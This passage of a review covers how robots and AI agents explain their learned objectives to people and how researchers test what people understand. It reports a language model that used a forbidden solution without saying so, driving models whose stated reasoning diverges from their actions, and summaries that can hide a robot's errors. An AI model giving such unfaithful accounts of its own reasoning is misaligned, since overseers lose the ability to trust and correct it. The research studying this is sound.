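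where φ lists the amount of each feature along a trajectory. For the detour in situation 1, this works out as 2p − 4 ≥ 0, so the laptop penalty p is at least 2. Situation 2 gives 10 − p ≥ 0, so it is at most 10. The smaller the region of weights that satisfies every constraint, the more the examples have taught, at least to an ideal learner.

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) found that people did not predict a robot's behaviour significantly better after seeing demonstrations that were more informative in theory. In the first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations per grid world and then predicted the robot's route in new ones. Those who saw the most informative demonstrations got 61% of the routes right, against 65% with moderately informative ones and 67% with the least informative. These differences were not significant,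 but people also rated demonstrations as less informative when they contained more information in theory. Demonstrations like situations 3 and 4, where the robot only just prefers one route, contain the most information and are the hardest to interpret.

A second study, with 108 people, tested whether it helps to start with easy demonstrations and work up to hard ones. Reversing the order made almost no difference to how well people did. On the hardest test questions, those who had seen only hard demonstrations did best, getting 46% right, compared with 34% for the easy-to-hard order. Making the demonstrations look simpler helped more. Some participants saw grids without unnecessary mud, in which little changed between demonstrations except the feature that altered the route. They got 45% of the hardest questions right, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered and varied grids. On the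 coffee table, this would mean clearing away everything but the laptop and moving only the laptop between demonstrations.

The 2021 method ignored what the viewer already believed, so it treated a demonstration as equally informative the second time. It also derived its constraints by comparing the robot's route with routes that change one action and then continue optimally, which people rarely have in mind. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) instead compares the robot's route with the counterfactual, the route the viewer would expect given what they have seen so far.

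Suppose the delivery robot first makes a two-step detour around mud. The viewer learns that the robot avoids mud but not how strongly, and may expect a four-step detour the next time. But the robot's penalty for crossing the mud is equal to three steps, so it drives straight through. This surprise gives the viewer an upper limit on the penalty. To find such demonstrations, the algorithm samples weights that the viewer might believe in, plans the route for each, and picks the demonstration that most shrinks the region of remaining weights. In the coffee example, the penalties 3, 4, 6 and 12 are still possible for a viewer who has seen situation 1. Situation 4 is the best next choice because it rules out both 6 and 12, while situations 2 and 3 each rule out only one penalty.

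The study had 216 participants, and the researchers excluded four as outliers. Each participant watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three grid worlds. Counterfactual selection had no significant effect overall, but it raised scores on hard questions from 37% to 44% and lowered them on easy questions from 90% to 83%. Participants also reported more mental effort with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. Introducing features a few at a time had no significant effect, perhaps because each grid world had only three.

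So the method seems worth using when the person will have to judge close cases and has time to think. Someone who only needs to know that the arm generally avoids laptops may do better with plainer examples.

### Testing and re-teaching

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a system that tests the learner between lessons, so it can respond to misunderstandings, which a fixed sequence of demonstrations cannot do. After a few demonstrations of one trade-off, such as crossing mud or taking extra steps to avoid it, the learner predicts the robot's route in a new grid. If the prediction is wrong, the system shows the correct route, gives a simpler demonstration of the point the learner missed, and tests again. After a second mistake, it gives only tests and corrections until the learner gets a test right.

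The system tracks the learner's likely beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of sampled weights whose probabilities it updates after every demonstration and answer. The update treats all weights consistent with the new evidence equally. The probability of the others falls exponentially with their distance from consistency, but doesn't drop to zero at once. This matters because learners contradict the model, for example by failing a test on something they were supposed to have learned. When the contradictions become too large, the filter restarts.

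The study compared three versions in two grid worlds, with 68 participants each. The open version gave only demonstrations, the partial version added tests with corrections, and the full version added further demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three. The study measured regret, which is how much less reward the participant's predicted route earns than the robot's best route. Average regret was 0.42 for the open version, 0.29 for the partial one and 0.24 for the full one. The full version's regret was 43% lower than the open version's (p = 0.027), but the partial version did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear how much the extra demonstrations add to simple corrections.

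Most of the benefit came from the harder grid world, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In this world, a robot can fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later steps, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how far away the skateboard is and how far the robot still has to go. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ between versions, even though some versions led to better predictions. In the skateboard world, people rated the partial version less usable than the open one, and some wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

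Narayan tried another idea from classroom teaching, using the same grid worlds. One group corrected wrong routes, based on common mistakes by earlier participants, and explained the errors. A second group explained their own predictions, and a control group only predicted. The study had 39 participants, 30 of whom returned about a day later for a second test. None of the differences between groups was significant. Both groups that gave explanations got slightly more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer. This pattern would be worth checking in a larger study.

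### Viewers who copy instead of inferring a reward

All of these methods assume that people infer a reward, and the written explanations in Narayan's study also give some evidence about this. Of the 25 participants who wrote explanations, 15 mostly discussed costs and trade-offs, and they predicted the robot's routes better than most of the others. But some participants copied what they had seen. One wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

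The difference matters when a new table resembles one the viewer has already seen. If the direct route is the same as in situation 2, with 8 steps and 1 laptop cell, but the detour now takes 11 steps instead of 18, a viewer who copies the earlier example will predict the direct route again. A viewer who has worked out that the penalty is about 4 will correctly predict the detour, which scores −11 against −12 for the direct route.

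Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built separate examples for the two kinds of viewer. In simulations, a learner usually did much worse with examples meant for the other kind. They then had 147 people predict an agent's actions in a grid of coloured squares or in a simulated HIV clinic, where the agent chose drugs based on six blood measurements.

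In the clinic task, 78% of participants described matching new patients to similar ones, and only one described inferring the agent's goal. Participants predicted correctly 45% of the time after seeing examples chosen for copying, and 33% of the time after seeing examples chosen for reward inference. In the grid task, the type of example made no difference, but participants who described inferring a reward got 66% right, while those who described copying got 27%. Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more when a task is unfamiliar. If so, examples chosen for reward inference suit a familiar setting, such as a table with a laptop on it, better than a machine whose workings the viewer cannot picture. For such a machine, it would be safer to show examples that resemble the cases the person will meet.

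### Critical states

Another approach does without a model of the viewer and shows the moments when the robot's choice matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting well:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Q(s,a) is the robot's estimate of its total reward if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can, |A| is the number of actions, and t is a threshold. Another definition picks the states where the robot's choice of action is least random. Either way, the method needs only the robot's policy or value estimates, so it also works for neural networks whose reward nobody can read as a list of weights.

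If we treat the two routes in the coffee example as two actions, the robot with a penalty of 4 has criticality scores of 2, 3, 1 and 0.5 in situations 1 to 4. A summary of its two most critical states would show what it does in situations 1 and 2, where a wrong choice matters most, but would leave penalties of 3, 4 and 6 possible. Machine teaching with an exact viewer picks situations 3 and 4, the two least critical, because choices between nearly equal options reveal more about the robot's weights.

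In the main study, 60 people judged two neural networks that steered a simulated car. One had trained for 10,000 iterations. The other had trained for 3,000 and failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw ten critical states, a one-minute drive, or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states said they would take control from the weaker network significantly more often than from the better one. They also rated the better network as more trustworthy, but this difference was not significant. Compared with the other groups, they were less inclined to take control from either network.

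An earlier study using the video game Pong indicates how such summaries can mislead. The researchers gave 72 people either a win rate or a hand-built set of critical states with at most one error. A wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced trust. Leaving out an important state did not significantly reduce it, although the omission suggests that the robot doesn't treat that state as important. Participants would also have taken control too often. Nearly half of those who had seen correct actions in both kinds of critical state would still have stepped in.

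A robot with the wrong reward is likely to leave out the states that would reveal the error, because it uses its own values to decide which states are critical. Suppose the coffee robot has learned a laptop penalty of 1, the threshold is 1.5, and situations 1 and 2 are the only ones available. Situation 1 scores 1 and situation 2 scores 4.5, so the robot shows only situation 2, where it takes the direct route, as the person would want. Nothing in this summary looks wrong, so the person would have to notice that situation 1 is missing. Choosing critical states with the person's values would avoid this gap. People can also use critical states as test questions.

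Many other summaries also depend on the robot's values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups critical states with methods that show short clips of important states and the moments before and after them. The best known of these methods is HIGHLIGHTS, which *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses as the standard video benchmark. A paper on Bayesian IRL in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that methods of this kind ignore what the viewer already believes, so a whole summary can show only behaviour that the viewer expected.

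They are also poor at showing how two robots differ. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) instead searched for states in which two agents would choose different actions. In their user studies, people who saw these disagreements were better at identifying the superior agent than people who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. Such a comparison would be useful after a software update. If the coffee robot's laptop penalty changed from 4 to 3, the comparison would have to show situation 3, the only one of the four in which the two versions take different routes.

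## Explaining a learned objective that cannot be read directly

A robot can read out its weights only if its reward is a short sum of features that people recognise. Many learned rewards are instead neural networks that take in a camera image or a description of the scene and return a score, and none of their many weights is the penalty for a laptop cell. A robot that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, may have no separate reward function to inspect. Its objective is only implicit in what it does.

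Engineers can sometimes learn the reward in a readable form, such as a decision tree, but this can hurt performance, as Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) note in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Other methods leave the learned network unchanged and study how its output depends on its input.

### Comparing two trajectories

Wehner and colleagues propose counterfactual trajectory explanations, which pair a segment of the robot's behaviour with another it could have followed from the same state, and give the average reward per step for each. Suppose a neural network has learned the coffee robot's usual penalties, 1 for each step and 4 for each laptop cell, but nobody can see them. In situation 1, the first six steps of the detour average −1, and the six-step direct route averages −14/6, or about −2.3. A person can conclude that something about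 the direct route lowers the score, which might be the laptop or a plate that the arm also passes. A second pair in which the arm passes only the plate would help the person tell which.

Averages can mislead when the segments differ in length. In situation 2, the whole detour averages −1 per step and the direct route averages −1.5, but the robot takes the direct route because its total is −12, compared with −18 for the detour. The main search algorithm avoids this problem by cutting both segments to the same length.

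To choose which pair to show, the algorithm rates each candidate on six criteria, scales the ratings to between 0 and 1, and takes their weighted sum. The table gives the best of the 30 sets of weights the researchers tried.

| Criterion | What the search prefers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the segments | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Segments with similar positions, actions and objects | 0.98 |
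| Sparsity | Short segments | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | 0.58 |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly favours some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | A counterfactual with a high reward compared with the original | 0.30 |

The algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It grows a tree of alternatives from each state of the original trajectory. Each branch is an action, and stopping counts as an action. In each round, the algorithm picks a promising branch, adds an action, takes random actions until it stops, rates the resulting pair, and uses the rating to update every branch that led there. After ten rounds it takes the best action and continues from the next state. Once it has tried every starting point, it keeps the highest-rated pair. A simpler algorithm departs from the original trajectory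 three times and then follows the robot's policy. The tree search took 14.9 seconds per explanation and reached an average rating of 1.44. The simpler algorithm took 5.5 seconds and averaged 1.32, while random pairs averaged 1.10.

The researchers tested the explanations on a reward that a network had learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a grid world, where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They used a second neural network instead of people as the reader. It was trained on 800 explanations and then predicted the rewards of segments it had not seen. The tree search led to the best predictions and random pairs led to by far the worst, but even the best predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, which leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained.

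A person would probably find the task harder. Nobody will study 800 pairs. The stand-in also received a list of 46 features that might matter, such as the average distance from an object, whereas a person has to think of them. The best weights for people may also differ. Giving sparsity more weight had little effect on the stand-in's performance or made it worse, but Wehner and colleagues point out that people can reason about only a few features at once.

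The search also relies on the robot's own policy. It gives priority to starting points where the policy is much more likely to choose one action than any other, and it drops actions that the policy would choose no more than 0.3% of the time. As with critical states, a robot with the wrong reward may therefore fail to show the cases that would reveal the error. Someone checking the coffee robot should also be able to enter their own trajectories, such as one that holds the cup over the keyboard, and see the score.

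### Saliency maps and reward bars

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output. Wehner and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which Michaud and colleagues used such maps to look for flaws in a learned reward. They also used occlusion maps, which show how covering part of the input changes the output, and checked their findings with handmade counterfactual inputs. For the coffee robot, a map might highlight the laptop. The user would then know that the laptop matters, but if the map shows only the strength of an effect, they couldn't tell whether the robot avoids laptops or seeks them out.

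Reward decomposition gives the direction and the amount. The robot learns a separate prediction for each kind of reward and chooses the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{steps}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{laptop}}(s,a)$$

The user sees each part as a bar. In situation 1, the detour's bars are −10 for steps and 0 for the laptop, and the direct route's are −6 and −8. The user can see that the laptop penalty decided this case, which a ranking of the weights would not show.

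The method works only if the reward is divided into named parts. A network that returns a single score has no such parts, so engineers have to build them in before training. The bars are also predictions, so if the robot's route passes closer to the laptop than the robot expects, the laptop bar will be too small even though the penalty itself is right.

Researchers tested both displays on 124 non-experts, who had to work out how an agent played a simple real-time strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both, or, in the control group, neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. One plausible reason is that the map shows what the agent is attending to and the bars show what it expects to gain or lose. The result does not establish that both displays are better than one, which would require comparing those groups directly.

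### Whether an explanation is true of the system

Suppose the coffee robot avoids people but ignores laptops. It takes a detour around someone sitting next to a laptop, and its screen then reads, "I went around to keep the coffee away from the laptop." The user is pleased with this explanation and won't find out that it is false until the laptop is alone on the table and the robot carries coffee over it.

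*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) defines faithfulness as agreement between the features that drive a decision and the features that its explanation emphasises. The natural test is to change only the factor that the explanation names and see whether the score or action changes. In this example, the robot still takes the detour when the laptop is removed and the person stays, which counts against the explanation.

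This isn't conclusive, though, because a robot that avoids both laptops and people might also keep to the detour just to avoid the person. Removing the person and leaving the laptop would distinguish the two cases. If the robot has a reward function to query, checking the direct route's score would also distinguish them, because a laptop penalty changes that score even when it doesn't change the choice of route.

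Some of the clearest results with this test come from language models rather than robots, and they show how often plausible explanations fail it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, studied reward models, the networks that score written answers during the training of language models. An explanation names a behaviour that supposedly earned one answer a higher score than another. They had a language model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Explanations by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed both halves of the test only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explainers they trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time.

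In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model maths questions with the solution in the prompt and told it not to use the solution. When they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points, so the model had been using it. The share of responses that acknowledged using the solution differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions. Training the model on preferences from a reward model usually made this mismatch worse. The reward model scores only the text, so it penalises a response that acknowledges using the solution and rewards one that uses it without saying so. A robot's explanations could come to leave out the same kind of information if its makers tuned them to people's ratings.

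### Robots that write out their reasoning

Some VLAs write a few sentences of reasoning before they act, so people can edit the text and see whether the robot acts differently. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot selects its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that robots trained with reasoning text can keep the improvement without writing the text at run time, so better performance is not evidence that the text drives the action.

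Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by intervention. For a single step of reasoning z, an observation o and an action a, their condition comes to

$$p(a \mid do(z = z'), o) = p(a \mid z')$$

The term do(z = z′) means that someone overwrites the robot's text with z′. The condition requires the action to follow the new text, without the camera image restoring the old action by another path. If someone changes "take the detour" to "take the direct route", the arm should take the direct route. Taken literally, this condition is too strict for most robots, because an arm also needs the image to steer between cups that aren't described in the text. It is more useful to ask how much of the decision passes through the text.

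By late 2026 there were enough experiments to give a first answer. Most used simulated robots or recorded drives. The experiments compare the text with the robot's actions but do not test what its readers come to believe about the robot.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models while keeping the camera images the same. A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

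$$\Delta = d(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{own}}) - d(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here d is the average distance between two planned paths, and a labeled "own" is the path that follows the model's unedited text. The table covers the three models run on the same 349 driving events. For scale, its middle columns give Δ as a percentage of how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked.

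| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Path went the stated way, left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 14% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text is a good guide to which way the car will go, and on a second dataset its path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. But the path depends more on the presence of text than on its content, so a passenger could use AutoVLA's statements to predict a turn but could not count on changing the turn by correcting them. In contrast, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision changes its path, but its own statements of left or right predict the direction no better than chance.

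The coin-toss result may be partly due to how the researchers scored direction. They used the side on which the path ended, but some of Alpamayo's statements concern small nudges within a lane. A correctly described nudge to the left on a road bending right would be scored as a contradiction.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images, removing an object that the model had given as a reason for its action. The model then stopped mentioning the object in its reasoning, which is encouraging, but its new path did not always match the manoeuvre it described.

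Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found an even weaker connection between text and movement in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. When the model's text included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly during the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not noticeably move in 76.1%. The cases without noticeable movement are hard to interpret, since the arm may still have been on its way to the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

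They then replaced the reasoning text in 100 episodes. The arm succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. None of these differences was significant, although the experiment could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points. However, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that this model's actions do depend on the reasoning in tasks where language alone sets the goal.

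Correcting the reasoning did help a simulated car. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to spot reasoning that was going wrong and steer it towards better continuations. With Alpamayo-1.5, this raised the share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct from 76% to 90%, and cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% over 300 difficult drives. The result fits the table, in which Alpamayo-1.5 responds most consistently to changes in meaning.

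Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* When they replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its F1 score for navigation decisions, which accounts for both missed and false answers, fell from 72% to 12%. They also trained models to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. These models performed better in both driving and manipulation, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer this order. But an explanation that comes after the decision cannot influence it, so editing the text is no longer a useful test. Testers have to change the scene instead and check whether the action and the explanation change together.

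An easier check is to look for contradictions. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to judge whether a driving model's description fits the scene, its justification fits the description, its decision fits the justification, and its path fits both the decision and the justification. A faithful model should pass all these checks, but passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful. The coffee robot in the earlier example would pass because there was a laptop, avoiding it is a good reason for a detour, and the robot took one.

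Compared with training only on path accuracy, rewarding a model for passing the critic's checks raised the share of fully consistent cases from 43% to 61% but made the path slightly less accurate. The researchers then inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 recorded scenes. One comparison model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but sped up. The new model's reasoning and path both responded properly in 7.6% of cases, against about 4.5% for the others. The difference, roughly five scenes against three, is too small to show that the training helped with hazards, and every model did poorly.

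Researchers can also make a robot follow the plan it writes. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model controlling a simulated arm often wrote a correct plan but failed to carry it out, for example by picking up the cream cheese instead of the soup. The researchers had the model propose ten sequences of actions, simulated the outcome of each, and used a vision-language model to find one whose outcome matched the plan. This raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combine familiar skills in new ways. A real robot would need a good simulation of its surroundings to do the same.

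With such a check, a person can rely more on the written plan to predict what the robot will do next, but they might still object to the plan itself. If the coffee robot writes that it will carry the cup over the keyboard, the check will help it do that.

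## Measuring what the person has understood

After a robot has explained its objective, researchers need to ask the person questions with right and wrong answers to find out whether the perceived objective matches the robot's. Asking how clear the explanation was, or how much the person now trusts the robot, is easier but doesn't test this. Someone who has watched the coffee robot only in situation 2 could give it top marks on both while wrongly believing that it ignores laptops.

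### Satisfaction, trust and understanding

Towers, Du and colleagues asked both kinds of question in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and picked its goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation and rated each kind from 1 to 5.

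| Explanation | Goals identified | Rated understanding | Rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Forecast of its next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Participants rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although they did little better than guessing with it. The reward forecast had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. A designer who went by the ratings would keep the description and drop the forecast. People may have felt they understood the agent because a sentence about its next move is easy to follow, but several goals can lead to the same move.

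Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared useful explanations from an AI agent with deliberately empty ones. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. One group read useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read only that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits, and a third got no explanation. On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the agent.

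Two other ratings did correlate with performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (r = −0.39), and so did people who rated the agent's explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32). But participants saw their error after every test question and filled in the survey afterwards, so they may have based these ratings on how well they had scored.

Trust is no better as a substitute for measuring understanding. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent. People's ratings of how explainable the agent was correlated at 0.56 with their trust in it, but at only 0.15 with the accuracy of their answers. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) also found a strong link between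 trust and satisfaction with explanations. Their 12 participants, two of them blind or visually impaired and the rest wearing eye masks, followed a robot guide dog that announced obstacles and turns. Each participant rated both trust and satisfaction after the same walk, so the link does not show that anyone could have predicted the robot's next turn.

Trust is also the wrong thing to measure, because it can fall as understanding improves. If the coffee robot has learned a laptop penalty of 1, a person who understands this should trust it less. A team that chose explanations by how much trust they produced would then favour the ones that made the error hard to see.

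In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a newer questionnaire that covers values directly. Its 13 items cover whether a system seems to understand what matters to its user and whether its actions seem to reflect it. They tested the items on 607 people and confirmed the two-part structure with another 259. The scale compares the perceived objective with the intended one, so someone who has seen only good behaviour could score a badly misaligned robot highly. Hegemann and colleagues say they measure perception because users have no access to a system's internal objectives. The scale could show whether people feel that a robot shares their priorities, but a separate test is needed to establish whether they know the robot's priorities.

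### Four tests of understanding

Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to assess how well a person knows a robot's reward function. Two concern its features, and the other two the behaviour it leads to.

In a free description, the person states the robot's objective in their own words. The question gives no hints, so it won't remind a person of the laptop if they never noticed it, but somebody has to interpret the answer. Mirenzi and Admoni included a small version of this in their teaching study. After each statement from the robot, participants had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." before continuing, although they could answer "not sure". Restating a message shows that a person has read it, but they may still be unable to use it.

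In feature selection, the person picks the robot's features from a list and ranks them. Let A with subscript R be the set of features and rankings that are true of the robot, and A with subscript H the set the person gives. The score is the number of items the two sets share, divided by the number of different items in both together:

$$s_{\text{select}} = \frac{|A_R \cap A_H|}{|A_R \cup A_H|}$$

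Suppose the coffee robot uses time and the laptop and ranks the laptop above time, which makes three items. The person picks time, the laptop and cup tilt, and ranks the laptop and tilt above time but doesn't rank those two against each other. That makes five items, including all three of the robot's, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A person who picks only time scores 1/3. A grader can score a free description with the same formula after turning it into a list of features and rankings.

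The score covers only the order of the features. Someone who thinks the laptop penalty is 12 instead of 4 still gets 1.0, even though they would expect the wrong route in situation 2. The score also counts every mistake equally, whether the person has imagined a minor feature or missed the one that decides most routes.

The third assessment shows the person several trajectories and asks which one the robot would prefer. The driving study in which people matched trajectories to a car's style used a test of this kind. With n questions, the score is the share of answers h that match the robot's choice r:

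$$s_{\text{choice}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h_i = r_i]$$

The question should be about the robot's preference, because people asked which route is better will give their own. The test also has to be long enough that guessing is unlikely to produce a good score. Someone who guesses on four questions with two options each has a 31% chance of getting at least three right.

Finally, the person demonstrates what the robot would do, for example by drawing its route. The score compares the total reward of their route with that of the robot's best route, both measured by the robot's reward function:

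$$s_{\text{demo}} = \frac{R(\tau_H)}{R(\tau^{*})}$$

If the best route earns 25 points and the person's earns 20, the score is 0.8. The ratio works only when the totals are positive. In situation 1, the robot's best route is the detour, at −10. A person who wrongly draws the direct route, at −14, scores −14/−10 = 1.4, which is higher than the 1 a perfect answer scores. The shaping bonus from earlier, which adds 6 points to every route that arrives, also changes the ratio without changing the behaviour. The totals become −4 and −8, and the same mistake scores 2.

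Dividing by the range between the best and worst routes fixes both problems:

$$s_{\text{range}} = \frac{R(\tau_H) - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the direct route is the worst one available, drawing it now scores 0 and drawing the detour scores 1. A longer detour of 12 steps that also avoids the laptop scores (−12 + 14)/(−10 + 14) = 0.5. The shaping bonus doesn't affect the score, because it cancels out in both the numerator and the denominator. The experimenter has to choose the worst route sensibly. If the arm could also wander around the table for 50 steps, at −50, the direct route would score 36/40 = 0.9, and nearly everyone would appear to understand the robot. The formula divides by zero when all routes have the same total, but such a table couldn't show whether the person understood the robot anyway.

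Sanneman and Shah combine the assessments into a feature score F, a policy score P and an overall score C. With equal weights, these are

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{free}} + s_{\text{select}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{s_{\text{choice}} + s_{\text{demo}}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{F + P}{2}$$

For the coffee robot, the range version should replace the demonstration score, because otherwise a wrong route would raise P. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* used assessments of reward understanding to compare kinds of explanation, and direct information did well.

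### Knowing the features and predicting the behaviour

An overall score makes sense only if the assessments measure roughly the same thing. Sanneman checked four measures of agreement in an experiment with people, followed by the factor analysis mentioned earlier. The analysis found two components: feature alignment, which concerns features and weights, and policy alignment, which concerns behaviour. This means that people who did well on one measure did not always do equally well on all the others. McKinlay and colleagues' review describes only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess alignment, and Sanneman's is one of them.

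Two people with the same overall score can therefore need different help. Someone might read the coffee robot's list of penalties, remember that the laptop counts for more than time, and get full marks on feature selection. For situation 2, they might still predict the 18-step detour, reasoning that the laptop matters more, but the robot takes the direct route. This person needs practice adding up penalties, and hearing the list again won't help much.

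A second person has only watched the robot. They believe that the arm stays near the edge of the table unless this would more than double the length of the trip. They correctly predict the detour in situation 1, where it takes 10 steps instead of 6, and the direct route in situation 2, where the detour would take 18 steps instead of 8. They would therefore pass a behavioural test that used only these two situations. But their rule fails in situations 3 and 4. They also list time and the edge of the table as the robot's features, rank the edge higher, and share only one item out of five with the robot, for a score of 0.2.

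The kind of agreement that matters more depends on the person's job. Sanneman says more generally that people's information needs depend on their role and context, and the matches below between jobs and kinds of agreement are inferences from that.

For someone teaching the robot, knowing which features its reward uses matters most. Sanneman and Shah argue that people can teach more efficiently if they understand the gaps in the robot's knowledge of the reward. A teacher who correctly predicts that the arm will go past the laptop in situation 1 still doesn't know whether the robot's penalty is too low, which calls for a better demonstration, or whether the robot has no laptop feature at all, which calls for adding one.

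Someone who works beside the arm mainly needs to know where it will go next. They could work safely while believing the theory about the edge of the table, as long as the layout stayed within the range where the theory happens to give correct predictions. A supervisor has to predict the route early enough to step in, and also needs to know the weights to work out what the robot will do on a table nobody has tried.

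### Running a test

The test should use situations that the person did not see during the explanation, because otherwise they could answer by repeating earlier examples. It should also include pairs of situations in which a small change makes the robot switch strategy. For the coffee robot, one could keep a direct route of 8 steps and 1 laptop cell, which the robot treats as equivalent to 12 steps without a laptop, and ask about detours of 9, 11, 13 and 16 steps. The robot takes the first two detours and refuses the last two.

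The answers to such a series also show something about what the person believes. Someone who expects the robot to take the 13-step detour but not the 16-step one is answering as if the laptop penalty were between 5 and 8. If their answers switch back and forth, they are probably guessing or using some other rule. To catch rules that have nothing to do with the laptop, the tester can remove it and ask about the same routes again. In situation 1 without a laptop, the robot takes the direct route, but the person with the theory about the table's edge still predicts the detour.

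Multiple-choice tests need wrong answers that are hard to rule out. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants who saw reward forecasts were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, but were close to chance on the other goals. Only that agent had negative rewards, so they could identify it by the minus sign alone. Participants who saw videos confused goals whose strategies overlapped. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one after energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly. A test for the coffee robot that offers "avoids laptops" and "avoids all electronics" as possible objectives should therefore include a table with a phone on it.

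A comparison group that gets no explanation is also useful, because many people would guess that a robot should keep coffee away from a laptop. In the pension study, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given none, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.073). The group given useful explanations did earn significantly higher bonuses for accuracy.

Testers should record confidence with each answer, because people who are sure of a wrong prediction have little reason to watch the robot closely. When Towers and colleagues described the agent's next action, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. With the videos, excluding the five answers given with the lowest confidence, accuracy rose from 31% among unconfident answers to 60% among very confident ones. In *Interactive Explanations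 for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), six of eight people who explored an agent's behaviour with an interactive tool adjusted their confidence for good reasons. Four of them lowered it after having to revise an answer or realising they had not found the exact one.

If people give their confidence as a probability, the Brier score combines it with correctness:

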